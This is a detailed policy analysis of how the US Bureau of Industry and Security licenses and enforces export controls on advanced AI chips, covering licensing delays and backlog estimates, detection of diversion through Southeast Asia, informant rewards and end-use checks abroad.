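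The duty on chip factories, or foundries, is easier to enforce. Since January 2025 they have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved designer or packaging company is involved, or the designer meets certain other criteria. The November rule makes the presumption harder to avoid for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A foundry has the design files and makes the silicon, so it can hardly claim it could not examine the product. Outsiders can sometimes check compliance too. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found silicon from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor that TSMC was not allowed to make.

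Part of the work this arrangement creates falls on the government, because a committee of officials has to vet each company that asks for approval. BIS (2026) postponed one of the scheme's deadlines, 13 April 2026, in a rule it published four days before that date. Such late postponements suggest that a rule may depend on more vetting than the agency or the companies can finish in time.

### Where BIS gets its technical knowledge

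BIS has its own technical staff, including a division for AI, computers and telecommunications that answers technical questions about the November rule. These staff have no commercial stake in the rules, but there are few of them, and their knowledge becomes outdated soon after they leave industry. The 38 engineers requested for 2027 would help only if BIS let some of them help draft rules as well as investigate.

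BIS has also used technical advisory committees, in which specialists from companies and universities advise officials, partly in closed sessions. Members can warn BIS privately that a threshold is easy to avoid, but many work for companies that would lose sales if BIS tightened it.

The firms subject to the controls know the most about their own chips. Nvidia could have told BIS in 2022 how easily it could slow a chip's links, but it had little reason to. Companies don't always want looser rules, though. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which created the presumption for foundries, responded to requests from the public. Foundries have good reason to want to know clearly what checks they must make.

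BIS usually hears from most companies too late to avoid a mistake, because export control law lets it skip the normal period of public comment before a rule takes effect. The November rule came into force on publication, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use them to challenge the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites. Secrecy does have an advantage, since buyers would use advance notice to stockpile chips. Closed advisory meetings would keep that advantage and still catch some errors, but only if BIS wants to consult, and the decline in contact with industry that Powers describes suggests it does not.

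The Energy Department could fill part of the gap. Its national laboratories buy and run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so their engineers know how chips perform in practice and have no stake in selling them. But BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which inspects data centres, with drafting the November rule.

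## Licensing: from application to decision

The export regulations give BIS 90 days to decide a licence application. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* reports an average of 62 days. But in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey of technology exporters, more than half of the companies reported average waits of over 180 days. Both figures can be right, because most applications to BIS do not involve chips and its average excludes applications it has not yet decided.

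### The 90-day clock

Suppose an American server builder applies for a license to ship Nvidia chips to a Malaysian operator. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the regulations on processing applications, licensing officers have 9 days after BIS enters the application in its electronic system to check how the exporter has classified the chips, ask for missing documents and decide whether other departments should see the case. If so, they send it to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal.

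A department that recommends refusal must cite its legal grounds. If a department does not answer within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where their officials discuss it and the chair, a Commerce appointee, decides. A department that disagrees with the chair can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where more senior officials vote. Further appeals go to a board of the four department heads and then to the President. The deadlines add up to 90 days.

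| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS reviews the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Other departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Board of department heads votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

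Few cases get past the second step. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* records that 614 of nearly 38,000 cases reached the Operating Committee that year, and 45 reached the Advisory Committee.

The 90-day clock stops while the applicant answers questions or considers a condition that officials have proposed. It also stops during a pre-licence check of the foreign buyer, if officials request the check and report the result promptly. Other reasons for stopping it include waiting for assurances from a foreign government and giving Congress the notice that some sales require. BIS made only 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025, so they can explain few of the long waits.

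The list of delays excluded from processing time does not include review by the bureau's own leaders. So if all four departments agree on day 39 and the application then waits for the under secretary, the days spent waiting count toward its processing time.

The deadline has little force, however. BIS does not automatically approve an application after 90 days, and the server builder would break the law by shipping without an answer. BIS can also return an application without action if it has errors that officers cannot resolve. If the exporter files again, the count restarts. BIS returned 4,998 applications in fiscal 2023, or 13 percent. Some of those exporters did not need a licence, so not all of them had to start again.

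### What BIS reported for 2025

BIS processed about a fifth fewer licence applications in calendar year 2025 than in fiscal 2023, but the average processing time rose from 38 days to 62. BIS emphasises that 62 days is well within the limit and close to the 2024 average of 60 days, even though a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews late in 2025.

The 2024 figure also shows that nearly all of the increase since 2023 came before the Trump administration took office. The departures of 2025 and the new leaders' closer control of licensing, which critics usually blame, therefore cannot have caused it.

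The average processing time covers applications for very different goods. In fiscal 2023 about half of the applications, 19,105, were for military, space and firearms items that BIS had taken over from the State Department. BIS approved 92 percent of applications in the largest group, mostly aircraft parts and other military equipment, and refused 0.3 percent. Shepardson reported for Reuters that, by official averages for fiscal 2022, applications involving China took about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all applications. A change in the number of firearms applications could therefore move the overall average without any change in how BIS handles chips.

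### What exporters report

The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated an average licensing time of 76 days for the first half of 2025. According to Transport Topics, the figure comes from the association's members and covers chips bound for allied countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain. BIS's 62-day figure covers different goods, destinations and dates, and the association's period included a pause in licensing early in the year. The companies that supplied the association's data also want faster approvals.

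A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that exporters need licences for chip sales to allies only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76-day figure covers a small group of unusual cases and is a poor guide to how long an ordinary chip sale to an ally takes.

CSIS ran its survey between January and March 2026. Three industry associations sent it to their members and asked for one response per company, from the person in charge of trade compliance. CSIS received 31 usable responses, about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry and almost all from companies with more than 500 employees. Of the companies that answered the question on waiting times, 56 percent reported an average of more than 180 days, 33 percent reported 300 days or more, and only 22 percent reported an average within the legal limit. The median was 210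 days for the 20 companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for 7 others.

Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* describes a second survey, carried out in July 2026 by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China. It also received 31 responses, but from a wider range of industries, including energy and healthcare. Two-thirds of the companies had applications that had been pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. A majority said that before the current administration, BIS had decided similar applications within one to three months.

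Neither survey can show how long a typical application takes. Companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer, as CSIS acknowledges, and the samples are so small that a third of respondents is about ten companies. The associations and the respondents also have an interest in looser or faster licensing. But the council's question about pending cases captures delays that official averages miss, and a compliance department can easily verify a wait of more than a year from its own files.

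The surveys are also compatible with BIS's average of 62 days. If one application in twenty took 300 days, the rest would need to average about 49 days.

### How many applications are waiting

The number of applications in the system can be estimated with a formula from the study of queues:

applications in process = decisions per day × average days per application

BIS decided about 30,500 license applications in 2025, or about 84 a day. At an average of 62 days each, about 5,200 were in process at any time. For 2014, Export Law Blog reports about 31,000 applications and an average processing time of 23 days.

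| Period | Decisions per day | Average days | Applications in process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 85 | 23 | about 2,000 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 104 | 38 | about 4,000 |
| 2025 | 84 | 62 | about 5,200 |

BIS made about as many decisions in 2025 as in 2014, but with more than twice as many applications waiting. The 2025 cases were probably harder, since the chip controls and most of the Russia controls did not exist in 2014.

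The estimate for 2025 is too low because the average includes only applications that BIS has decided. If BIS had set aside 1,000 applications in January and still had them in December, the average would still be 62 days and the formula would still give 5,200, but the true number would be 6,200. If BIS then decided all 1,000 after waits of 300 days, the average would rise to about 70 days, so clearing a backlog temporarily makes the official record look worse.

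Bloomberg's reporting suggests that BIS's licensing backlog grew by thousands of cases in 2025. Two people familiar with the data said that processed licences fell by about 25 percent that year, while the person familiar with the bureau's operations said that applications fell by 15 percent. A 25 percent fall to 30,500 implies about 40,700 decisions in 2024. If BIS decided as many applications as it received in 2024, it would have received about 34,600 in 2025, about 4,100 more than it decided. The percentages come from anonymous sources and may not cover exactly the same cases.

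The delays may have caused some of the fall in applications. Several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain sales because they could not predict when they would get a licence.

### What the other departments can see

Reviewers at State, Defense and Energy have 30 days to review an application, but GAO found that they often have to search for information about who the buyer is. They receive applications through a classified Defense Department system, while BIS processes them in an unclassified one. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, and Defense and Energy officials said that few of their staff have access to it. BIS does not attach the reports to the applications, so Energy's reviewers do not always know that a report exists.

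Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended refusing an application just to start the dispute procedure, because BIS shares more information before Operating Committee meetings. Otherwise, a reviewer who can't find a report within 30 days has to make a recommendation without it or let the deadline pass, which counts as no objection. This practice takes up the committee's time with cases where there may be no disagreement.

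Limited capacity is partly to blame. BIS told GAO that it improves its systems as resources allow, and that the Defense Department would have to make any changes to the classified system. But giving more reviewers access to an existing website should cost little, so BIS could fix part of the problem without new money.

In the dispute over removed licence conditions, Defense officials cited seven licences that they said BIS had changed after the Operating Committee agreed on the terms. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licences. It said the conditions on three of these repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those on the other two concerned goods or uses that were not part of the application. BIS said it had in the end imposed conditions on the remaining two licences.

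BIS cited a 2014 memorandum on standard licence terms to justify removing the conditions. Defense officials answered that the memorandum does not allow BIS to remove conditions on its own. In 2023 BIS agreed to send such disagreements through the dispute procedure, but GAO noted that this might not help because the seven licences had already been through it.

Defense officials discovered the licence changes only when they looked up old cases as precedents, so nobody outside BIS knows how many others there are. The seven known licences are very few among tens of thousands, and BIS's reasons for the five sound harmless, but a repeated condition can be useful because the exporter has to tell the buyer which licence conditions apply to it.

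### Too few staff, personal review or stricter scrutiny

Critics blame the delays on the loss of experienced licensing staff and on the bureau's leaders, who insist on reviewing individual cases. BIS responds that its predecessors approved too much. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that officials had been "rubber-stamping" licences, even for sensitive technologies. Under each explanation, delays would occur at a different point in the process.

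| Explanation | Where applications would wait | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few licensing officers | At the start, before an officer takes the case | Longer waits for all destinations, especially in divisions that lost the most staff |
| Personal review by leaders | At the end, after the departments have agreed | Long waits even where nobody objected |
| Stricter scrutiny | In the middle, while officials question the applicant and each other | More refusals, more conditions and more disputes |

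Companies told CSIS that license applications wait a long time before BIS assigns an officer, and that BIS has too few people who understand semiconductors. Several also said that applications to export to China seemed to be held at the final stage until the leadership gave guidance.

The leaders' involvement began before Kessler took office. In February 2025 the acting under secretary, James Rockas, asked to review licences and the process for granting them, and officers put some applications on "hold", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). A former official wrote to senators that staff were printing out applications on which all departments had agreed so that the acting under secretary could decide them personally, and called this a violation of export control law (Export Compliance Daily, *Led by Project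 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, 2025).

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Kessler can block any licence through a computer system, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often insists on making the final decision. The person familiar with the bureau's operations denied the claim about Lutnick. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, so a leader who spent three minutes on each would need more than five hours a day.

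The evidence that the Biden administration rubber-stamped licences is weaker than BIS suggests. BIS's strongest evidence is that the administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The annual rate fell from over 500 to about 21, which shows a real change of policy. But BIS explained in 2024 that many of the earlier approvals followed policies from 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term, and that some were for office furniture and exercise equipment (Export Compliance Daily (2024)).

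The high overall approval rate, 85 percent in fiscal 2023, also proves little. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies rarely pay to prepare an application they expect BIS to refuse. BIS also refused or returned about 30 percent of applications for China in fiscal 2022.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022 and found none that broke the regulations. Even if the cases were chosen at random, the sample is too small to rule out errors in up to about 4 percent of approvals, or some 700 licences. The audit also tested only whether officers followed the rules, and Kessler could reply that the rules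 were too lax.

Stricter scrutiny should produce refusals, and a refusal need not take longer than an approval. A year without an answer has the same effect on the sale as a refusal, but the exporter gets no reasons and has no decision to appeal. BIS could use such delays to block exports to China without announcing a policy, perhaps to avoid upsetting trade negotiations. Extra licensing officers would not speed up those cases, because the delay would be a political choice.

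The shutdown accounts for a small part of the 2025 average. If all work had stopped for 43 days, the roughly 5,200 applications in process would each have waited 43 days longer, which would have added about 7 days to the year's average. Applications that arrived during the shutdown would have added another 2 or 3 days.

BIS could settle most of the argument by publishing how long applications spend at each stage, separately for China and for chips. Its report for fiscal 2025 omits the numbers of applications approved, refused and returned, which the 2023 report included. Warren has asked the department how many applications it received, whether Kessler reviews them personally, and whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee still meet regularly. The bipartisan bill *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require regular reports to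 Congress. It would also order a GAO audit of licensing, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*.

### How a backlog weakens enforcement

Licensing officers also make the determinations that investigators need before they can pursue an illegal export. BIS completed 3,411 of these in fiscal 2023, more than half for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. When applications pile up, pressure to clear them can leave officers less time for determinations, which can slow criminal cases in other departments as well.

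Companies that are unsure whether a product needs a licence can ask BIS to classify it. Under the regulations, BIS should answer within 14 days, but in fiscal 2023 it took 201 days on average. An exporter that cannot wait has to rely on its own judgement, and if it is wrong, investigators may later have to deal with a violation that a prompt answer would have prevented. These delays began before the departures of 2025 and Kessler's reviews, so they are some of the clearest evidence of a long-standing shortage of technical staff.

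Agencies also need staff time to check whether exporters keep to their licence conditions, separately from any inspection of the buyer abroad. In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 11,360 licences for military items, and the division that licenses those items carried out 79 compliance reviews. About 11 of the reviews found apparent violations. BIS may have chosen exporters it already suspected, so the rate among all licence holders is probably lower, but more reviews would probably find more violations.

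Conditions on chip licences are harder to check than those on aircraft parts. For H200 sales to China, for example, BIS has to compare everything the exporter certified with what it later does. A manager short of staff will be tempted to postpone that work, because companies and members of Congress complain about late licences but rarely about unread reports.

A slow process can also draw officials' attention to the wrong applications. Some companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler tells companies that complain to call him if they want a licence approved. If so, persistent companies get attention first, whether or not their sales carry the most risk.

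BIS also learns about the market from exporters, and that contact has shrunk. According to sources in a Reuters report carried by Marine Link, Kessler urged staff soon after he took office to limit communication with companies. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 57 percent of companies complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers. An officer who speaks to a chip company every week may hear about a suspicious buyer before anyone files an application. If customers turn to foreign suppliers instead, BIS does not learn of the sale.

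The November 2026 rule will add to the licensing workload. If it brings 500 additional difficult applications a year and each takes 40 hours, they will take 20,000 hours, or the full working year of about 12 officers. The bureau has already lost at least 15 officers.

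## Spotting diversion in data, tips and intelligence

Smugglers either don't apply for export licences or name a false buyer, so BIS can't rely on licence applications to spot them. It usually finds a reason to look at a shipment when records don't match. Suppose a three-month-old trading company in Kuala Lumpur buys $50 million of AI servers. The address on the export declaration is a small office, a bank has reported that the money came from Hong Kong, and the Malaysian company register lists a director who also runs a firm in Shenzhen. None of this proves diversion, since honest cloud companies also start small and borrow abroad, but it justifies a subpoena to the seller or a visit to the buyer.

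| Source | What it shows | Who holds it | How BIS gets it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export declarations | Exporter, declared buyer, type of goods, value | Census Bureau and US customs | Access to the filing system | Usually before the goods leave |
| Bank reports | Who paid whom, and what looked odd | Treasury | Searches and referrals | Weeks or months after the payment |
| Company records | Orders, emails, delivery addresses, serial numbers | Sellers and distributors | Subpoenas, inspections, voluntary disclosures | Often years after the sale |
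| Informants | The real customer, and who knew | Employees, competitors | Tips to BIS or another agency | At any time |
| Foreign customs data | Goods entering and leaving a third country | Foreign governments | Requests, published totals, commercial data | Weeks or months after shipment |
| Classified intelligence | Conversations and plans that smugglers hide | Intelligence agencies | Reports to staff with clearances | From hours to years |

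### What each kind of record is worth

Export declarations are the only source that regularly reaches BIS in time to stop a shipment. Exporters file them electronically, 24 hours before loading for sea freight and two hours before departure for air freight. BIS detained 705 shipments of all kinds and made 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

The form's weakness is that the exporter fills it in, and it has no field for a chip's serial number. In a Texas chip smuggling case, prosecutors allege that one defendant discussed giving American officials false information about the final customer, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

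Banks report suspicious payments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, within 30 days of noticing them, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. In 2023 FinCEN and BIS gave banks a keyword to use in reports of possible export control evasion, so that agents could find them among the millions that banks file each year. Banks know who made a payment but rarely know what goods were shipped.

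Company records contain much more detail. Exporters must keep them for five years, and some companies disclose their own mistakes in the hope of a smaller penalty. When a company doesn't come forward, BIS needs a suspicion before it asks for records, and by then the chips may be long gone. The records may also be incomplete because the company never collected the information. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026) reports that Nvidia had relatively few checks for vetting customers and tracking sales, and that it flouted its own block list.

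Chinese company registers and procurement notices can expose front companies, but only to people who can read them. A former BIS official told House committee staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

### The blind spot after the first sale

A US export declaration names the first foreign buyer and may label it a reseller. No one files another US form when that buyer resells the servers. If the servers go from Singapore to China, the seller files customs papers only in Singapore. BIS also gets no declaration for chips that ship directly from a Taiwanese factory to a server builder in a third country, because exporters file only for goods that leave the United States.

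Sales within the United States produce no export declaration. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners. Some such companies later leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). If these companies ship the chips from California, an analyst reading the export declaration sees an American exporter.

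Singapore's and Malaysia's customs authorities hold the missing records, but they generally keep individual declarations confidential. They publish totals by product categories that mix AI servers with ordinary computers. A jump in the totals might help BIS decide which country to look at, but not which company.

Matt Borman, who left BIS in early 2025 after more than two decades there, wants the bureau to know what goods leave third countries and where they go. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, he compares this with a change during George W. Bush's second term, when BIS could first see clearly what exporters shipped under their licences. That information matters because exporters use only about half of the licences BIS approves. Another former senior official, Kevin Wolf, urged Congress in 2023 to fund better computer systems so that BIS could use commercial data. BIS can buy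 shipment records from certain countries from private firms, without negotiating with a foreign government.

With records from Singapore, an analyst could compare the servers a company imported with those it sent on. A smuggler could still declare servers as something else, but lying to Singapore's customs is an offence, which would give the local police a reason to act. The main obstacle is getting consent, since both countries earn a great deal from goods passing through their ports and neither has an obvious reason to give a foreign agency its traders' records. A larger BIS budget would not persuade them, though it would pay for people to read the data if the governments agreed.

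### Access to intelligence

Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn things that no commercial record contains, such as the content of a broker's conversation with the real customer. BIS is not an intelligence agency, but export control law requires other departments to give it information that bears on enforcement, as far as they can while protecting their sources and methods. In practice, the agency that collected the information has a large say in how much BIS sees.

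Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) need security clearances to read classified intelligence, and the background investigation for the highest level takes months. They must read the most sensitive material in secure rooms, without their phones or ordinary computers, and agents whose offices have no such room must travel to one. BIS places agents in 14 FBI field offices, which helps because the FBI has its own secure rooms and analysts. When an experienced official leaves, BIS loses that person's knowledge and clearance, and a replacement may wait months before seeing the same reports.

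BIS can send questions to the intelligence agencies, but it can't order them to collect anything. The agencies follow national priorities, so a question about a shell company in Malaysia competes with questions about Chinese missiles. They also can't normally target an American company without a court order, so BIS has to use subpoenas and search warrants to learn about the American side of a deal.

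Intelligence is even harder to use in court. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with an unclassified summary. If the judge decides the defendant needs the original and the agency refuses to release it, prosecutors may have to drop the charge. Investigators therefore tend to treat intelligence as a tip and rebuild the case from emails and bank records. That takes extra months, and sometimes those records don't exist. BIS can use secret evidence more freely when it blacklists a foreign company, because no criminal trial follows.

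### Analysts and their computers

The Office of Enforcement Analysis, part of BIS's enforcement unit, turns these records into leads. According to BIS's job description, its analysts must be able to research a target in all available sources and master "multiple database and computer systems". The office probably has well under 100 analysts, because investigators fill about 150 of the enforcement unit's 247 positions, and the other 97 or so include managers and staff who enforce a separate law on foreign boycotts. Sheppard Mullin describes 57 of the posts in the 2027 request as new analysts for this office, which would enlarge it by more than half.

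As of August 2024, the core computer systems dated from 2006 and had changed little since. Staff could search the licensing database for only one organisation at a time. Some fields needed an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated". This is a serious fault when the targets are Chinese companies whose names have several English spellings. To get a complete list, several analysts would run overlapping searches, export the results to Excel and compare their spreadsheets. Agents kept case files in a separate system that could not search the text inside documents, so they opened files one by one.

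Borman describes a "significant step up" in data analysis at BIS under the Biden administration. In that period BIS introduced the Commerce Screening System, which officials expected to help raise the number of licence applications screened each year from about 800 to roughly 40,000, according to *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. Screening every application is an improvement, but the results depend on the quality of the watch lists and records used.

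BIS officials estimated in 2024 that modernising the bureau's computer systems would cost $25 million a year for four years. That annual sum would pay for about 50 new enforcement posts at the bureau's budget rate. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) included an item for the modernisation, but Congress passed a full-year stopgap funding bill instead. None of the increase requested for 2026 was for computer systems.

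Peters (2026), the head of enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that BIS would prioritize "advanced analytics" as well as hiring, but did not name a sum. Neither Peters nor Kessler mentioned AI tools for analysts in their prepared testimony in 2026. Current language models could do much of the tedious work, such as matching Chinese and English company names or reading procurement notices. The models would first need clean access to the records, and classified material would require a secure version.

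### Two thousand false alarms

Even good software produces more false alerts than true ones, because illegal shipments are rare. Suppose BIS screens 100,000 shipments a year, and 50 of them are illegal. A filter that flags 90 percent of the illegal shipments and 2 percent of the legal ones would produce 45 true alerts and 1,999 false ones, so about one alert in 45 would be real.

If an analyst needs an eight-hour day to check each alert and works 1,700 hours a year, BIS needs about 10 analysts to check 2,044 alerts a year (2,044 × 8 ÷ 1,700). The table gives the number of analysts under other assumptions.

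| Case | Alerts | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: one day per alert | 2,044 | 10 |
| Filter flags 5 percent of legal shipments | 5,043 | 24 |
| Filter flags 0.5 percent of legal shipments | 545 | 3 |
| One week per alert | 2,044 | 48 |
| Half an hour per alert to discard nine in ten false ones, then a week for each of the rest | 2,044 | 6 |
| One million shipments, 500 of them illegal | 20,440 | 96 |

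The last case would occupy about as many people as BIS could have in its analysis office. The fifth case shows how much staff time a quick first check saves, provided that analysts don't dismiss real violations along with the false alarms. A quick check requires a system that shows the buyer's licences, earlier inspections and ownership on one screen, which the 2006 systems did not do.

Better computers would remove a good deal of the need to hire more analysts. In 2022 CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* argued that fairly modest spending could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive. BIS staff estimated at the time that they spent about 80 percent of their hours looking for data and 20 percent analysing it. If software removed all the searching, an analyst could handle five times as many alerts, so a tenfold gain would also require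 faster analysis.

The example's 90 percent detection rate is optimistic because smugglers write their declarations to look ordinary, and no filter on US declarations can flag a resale that never appears in them. At the Bureau of Industry and Security's benchmark of 6 to 10 cases per agent, investigating the 45 true alerts would occupy another 5 to 8 agents. The bureau reports that its agents already have an average of 19 leads each on top of their cases.

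### Paying informants

An insider can identify the one shipment in 2,000 that matters. In March 2025 Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports rewards for informants. Insiders can also report the resales that US declarations miss.

BIS's budget already allows it to pay informers, and FinCEN runs a reward programme that covers money laundering and sanctions. But FinCEN pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a tip that leads only to a civil penalty from BIS does not qualify for a FinCEN reward.

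The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would create a separate whistleblower programme at BIS and protect informants from retaliation. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). It was pending in the House in June. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). As introduced, the bill limited rewards to cases with penalties above $1 million, allowed foreigners to claim them, and funded them from fines rather than congressional appropriations.

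BIS probably couldn't use more tips, since it can't follow up on the leads it has. IAPS argues, plausibly, that insiders would supply better leads, with documents attached. If one tip in five were sound, BIS would find 45 real cases by reviewing 225 reports instead of 2,044 alerts. However, the bill as introduced gave BIS 60 days to judge each report and required a formal investigation of every credible one, so tips would take priority over leads that might be more important.

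Extra leads also don't help if officials stop the cases for other reasons. Insiders told CBS News that chip cases had "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). The department says it acted "strictly by the book" in the best-known inquiry, into Megaspeed (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

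Rewards would work least well against the small resellers in Singapore and Malaysia that often handle smuggled chips, because a shell company with no American assets may never pay a fine, leaving the informant with nothing. The incentive is much stronger for employees of large server builders and distributors, many of which are headquartered in the United States and can pay.

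## Inspecting buyers abroad

BIS can identify suspicious buyers from tips or odd shipping records, but someone usually has to inspect the servers in person. Export control officers do most of these inspections. They have no police powers abroad, so they can enter a building only if the buyer agrees and, in some countries, only if the government also agrees.

### An end-use check, step by step

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 125 servers containing 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Analysts in Washington pick the company for a check, perhaps because it is new or its address looks wrong. They send an officer in Singapore the invoice, the declared location and any licence conditions. The officer contacts the Malaysian authorities, who may want to send someone along, and arranges a date with the company.

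At the data centre, the officer asks the managers what the company does and who its customers are, then finds the machines and compares their serial numbers with the seller's list. The number on a server's case does not identify the eight chips inside, which someone could have removed, so the officer has to ask an administrator to read the chips' serial numbers through the server's software.

The officer then reports to Washington that the buyer seems reliable, that it seems unreliable, or that the officer could not establish either. After a bad report, licensing officers can refuse the buyer's later applications, agents can open an investigation, and BIS can propose adding the buyer to the Entity List.

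At two minutes a server, counting 125 servers takes about four hours, but a site with 10,000 chips has 1,250 servers and would take a full working week. Checking 30 servers at random would reveal at least one missing about 96 percent of the time if a tenth of the servers were gone. If only 2 percent were gone, which is 200 chips at that site, it would reveal one less than half the time. The officer also has to choose the sample, since a manager who leads the tour will avoid the empty racks.

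BIS visits some foreign buyers before it decides on a licence. A pre-licence check can prevent a bad sale because the officer can see whether the buyer has a real business and a building with enough electricity and cooling for the servers it wants, but there are no chips to count yet. A post-shipment check, such as the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, shows whether the goods arrived, but by then the seller can no longer stop the delivery.

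BIS reports 1,786 post-shipment checks in fiscal 2025 and only 54 pre-licence checks, about one for every 560 licence applications. More pre-licence checks would suit AI chips, which a buyer can move within days of delivery, but would also lengthen the wait for a licence.

### Twelve officers, then 25

Before the 2026 budget, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers for the whole world. Its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* lists their posts as Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa, and calls the number "far too few". According to Axios (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation cited reports of just two officers for all of China. Singapore was the only post in Southeast Asia, and with 12 officers in ten cities, it had at most three and probably one or two.

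The bureau planned to expand from 12 officers to 30 in fiscal 2026, Axios (2025) reported when Kessler defended the request. Congress funded only part of the bureau's expansion that year. In July 2026 Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, and Mondaq identifies them as export control officers. He gave the figure alongside counts of funded positions, so some of the 25 posts may still be empty.

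| Fiscal year | Officers abroad | End-use checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | more than 1,440, in 60 countries |
| 2025 | 12 | 1,840, in 73 countries |
| 2026 | 25 | no figure yet |
| 2027, requested | 65 | |

The 40 extra officers in the 2027 request would more than double the corps again, but the stopgap budget does not pay for them. The 2026 request budgeted $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, or about $650,000 for each of the 30 officers planned then, if the sum covers nothing else.

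The number of checks rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, before most of the new officers could have arrived. Officers carried out about 88 percent of the 2025 checks, and domestic agents travelled to some of the places that no officer covers. If there were 12 officers, each averaged about 135 checks, or nearly three a week. At that pace, few visits can have included a thorough inventory of a large data centre. BIS's annual report does not break the checks down by country or product, so it is unclear how many were in China or Southeast Asia, or how many involved chips.

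### Consent in China

Under an understanding that the United States and China reached in 2004, the Chinese commerce ministry schedules each visit by an American officer to a company in China, and its officials go along. The ministry can therefore refuse a visit without saying so, by never setting a date, and the company has time to prepare for any visit that does take place.

Until 2022, a Chinese buyer lost little when its government blocked a check. BIS set two deadlines on 7 October that year, the day it issued the first chip controls. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of putting the buyer on the Unverified List, a warning list of companies whose reliability BIS could not confirm. Exporters can't use licence exemptions to supply a listed company, and must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence.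 If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

The ministry responded quickly. BIS had put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that same day, and by mid-December it had removed about 25 Chinese names because the ministry had allowed checks that satisfied BIS. It removed another 27 in August 2023, a week before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December 2022. So the policy got American officers into Chinese companies they could not visit before, and BIS carried out its threat, at least against a country with which the United States had little trade left to lose.

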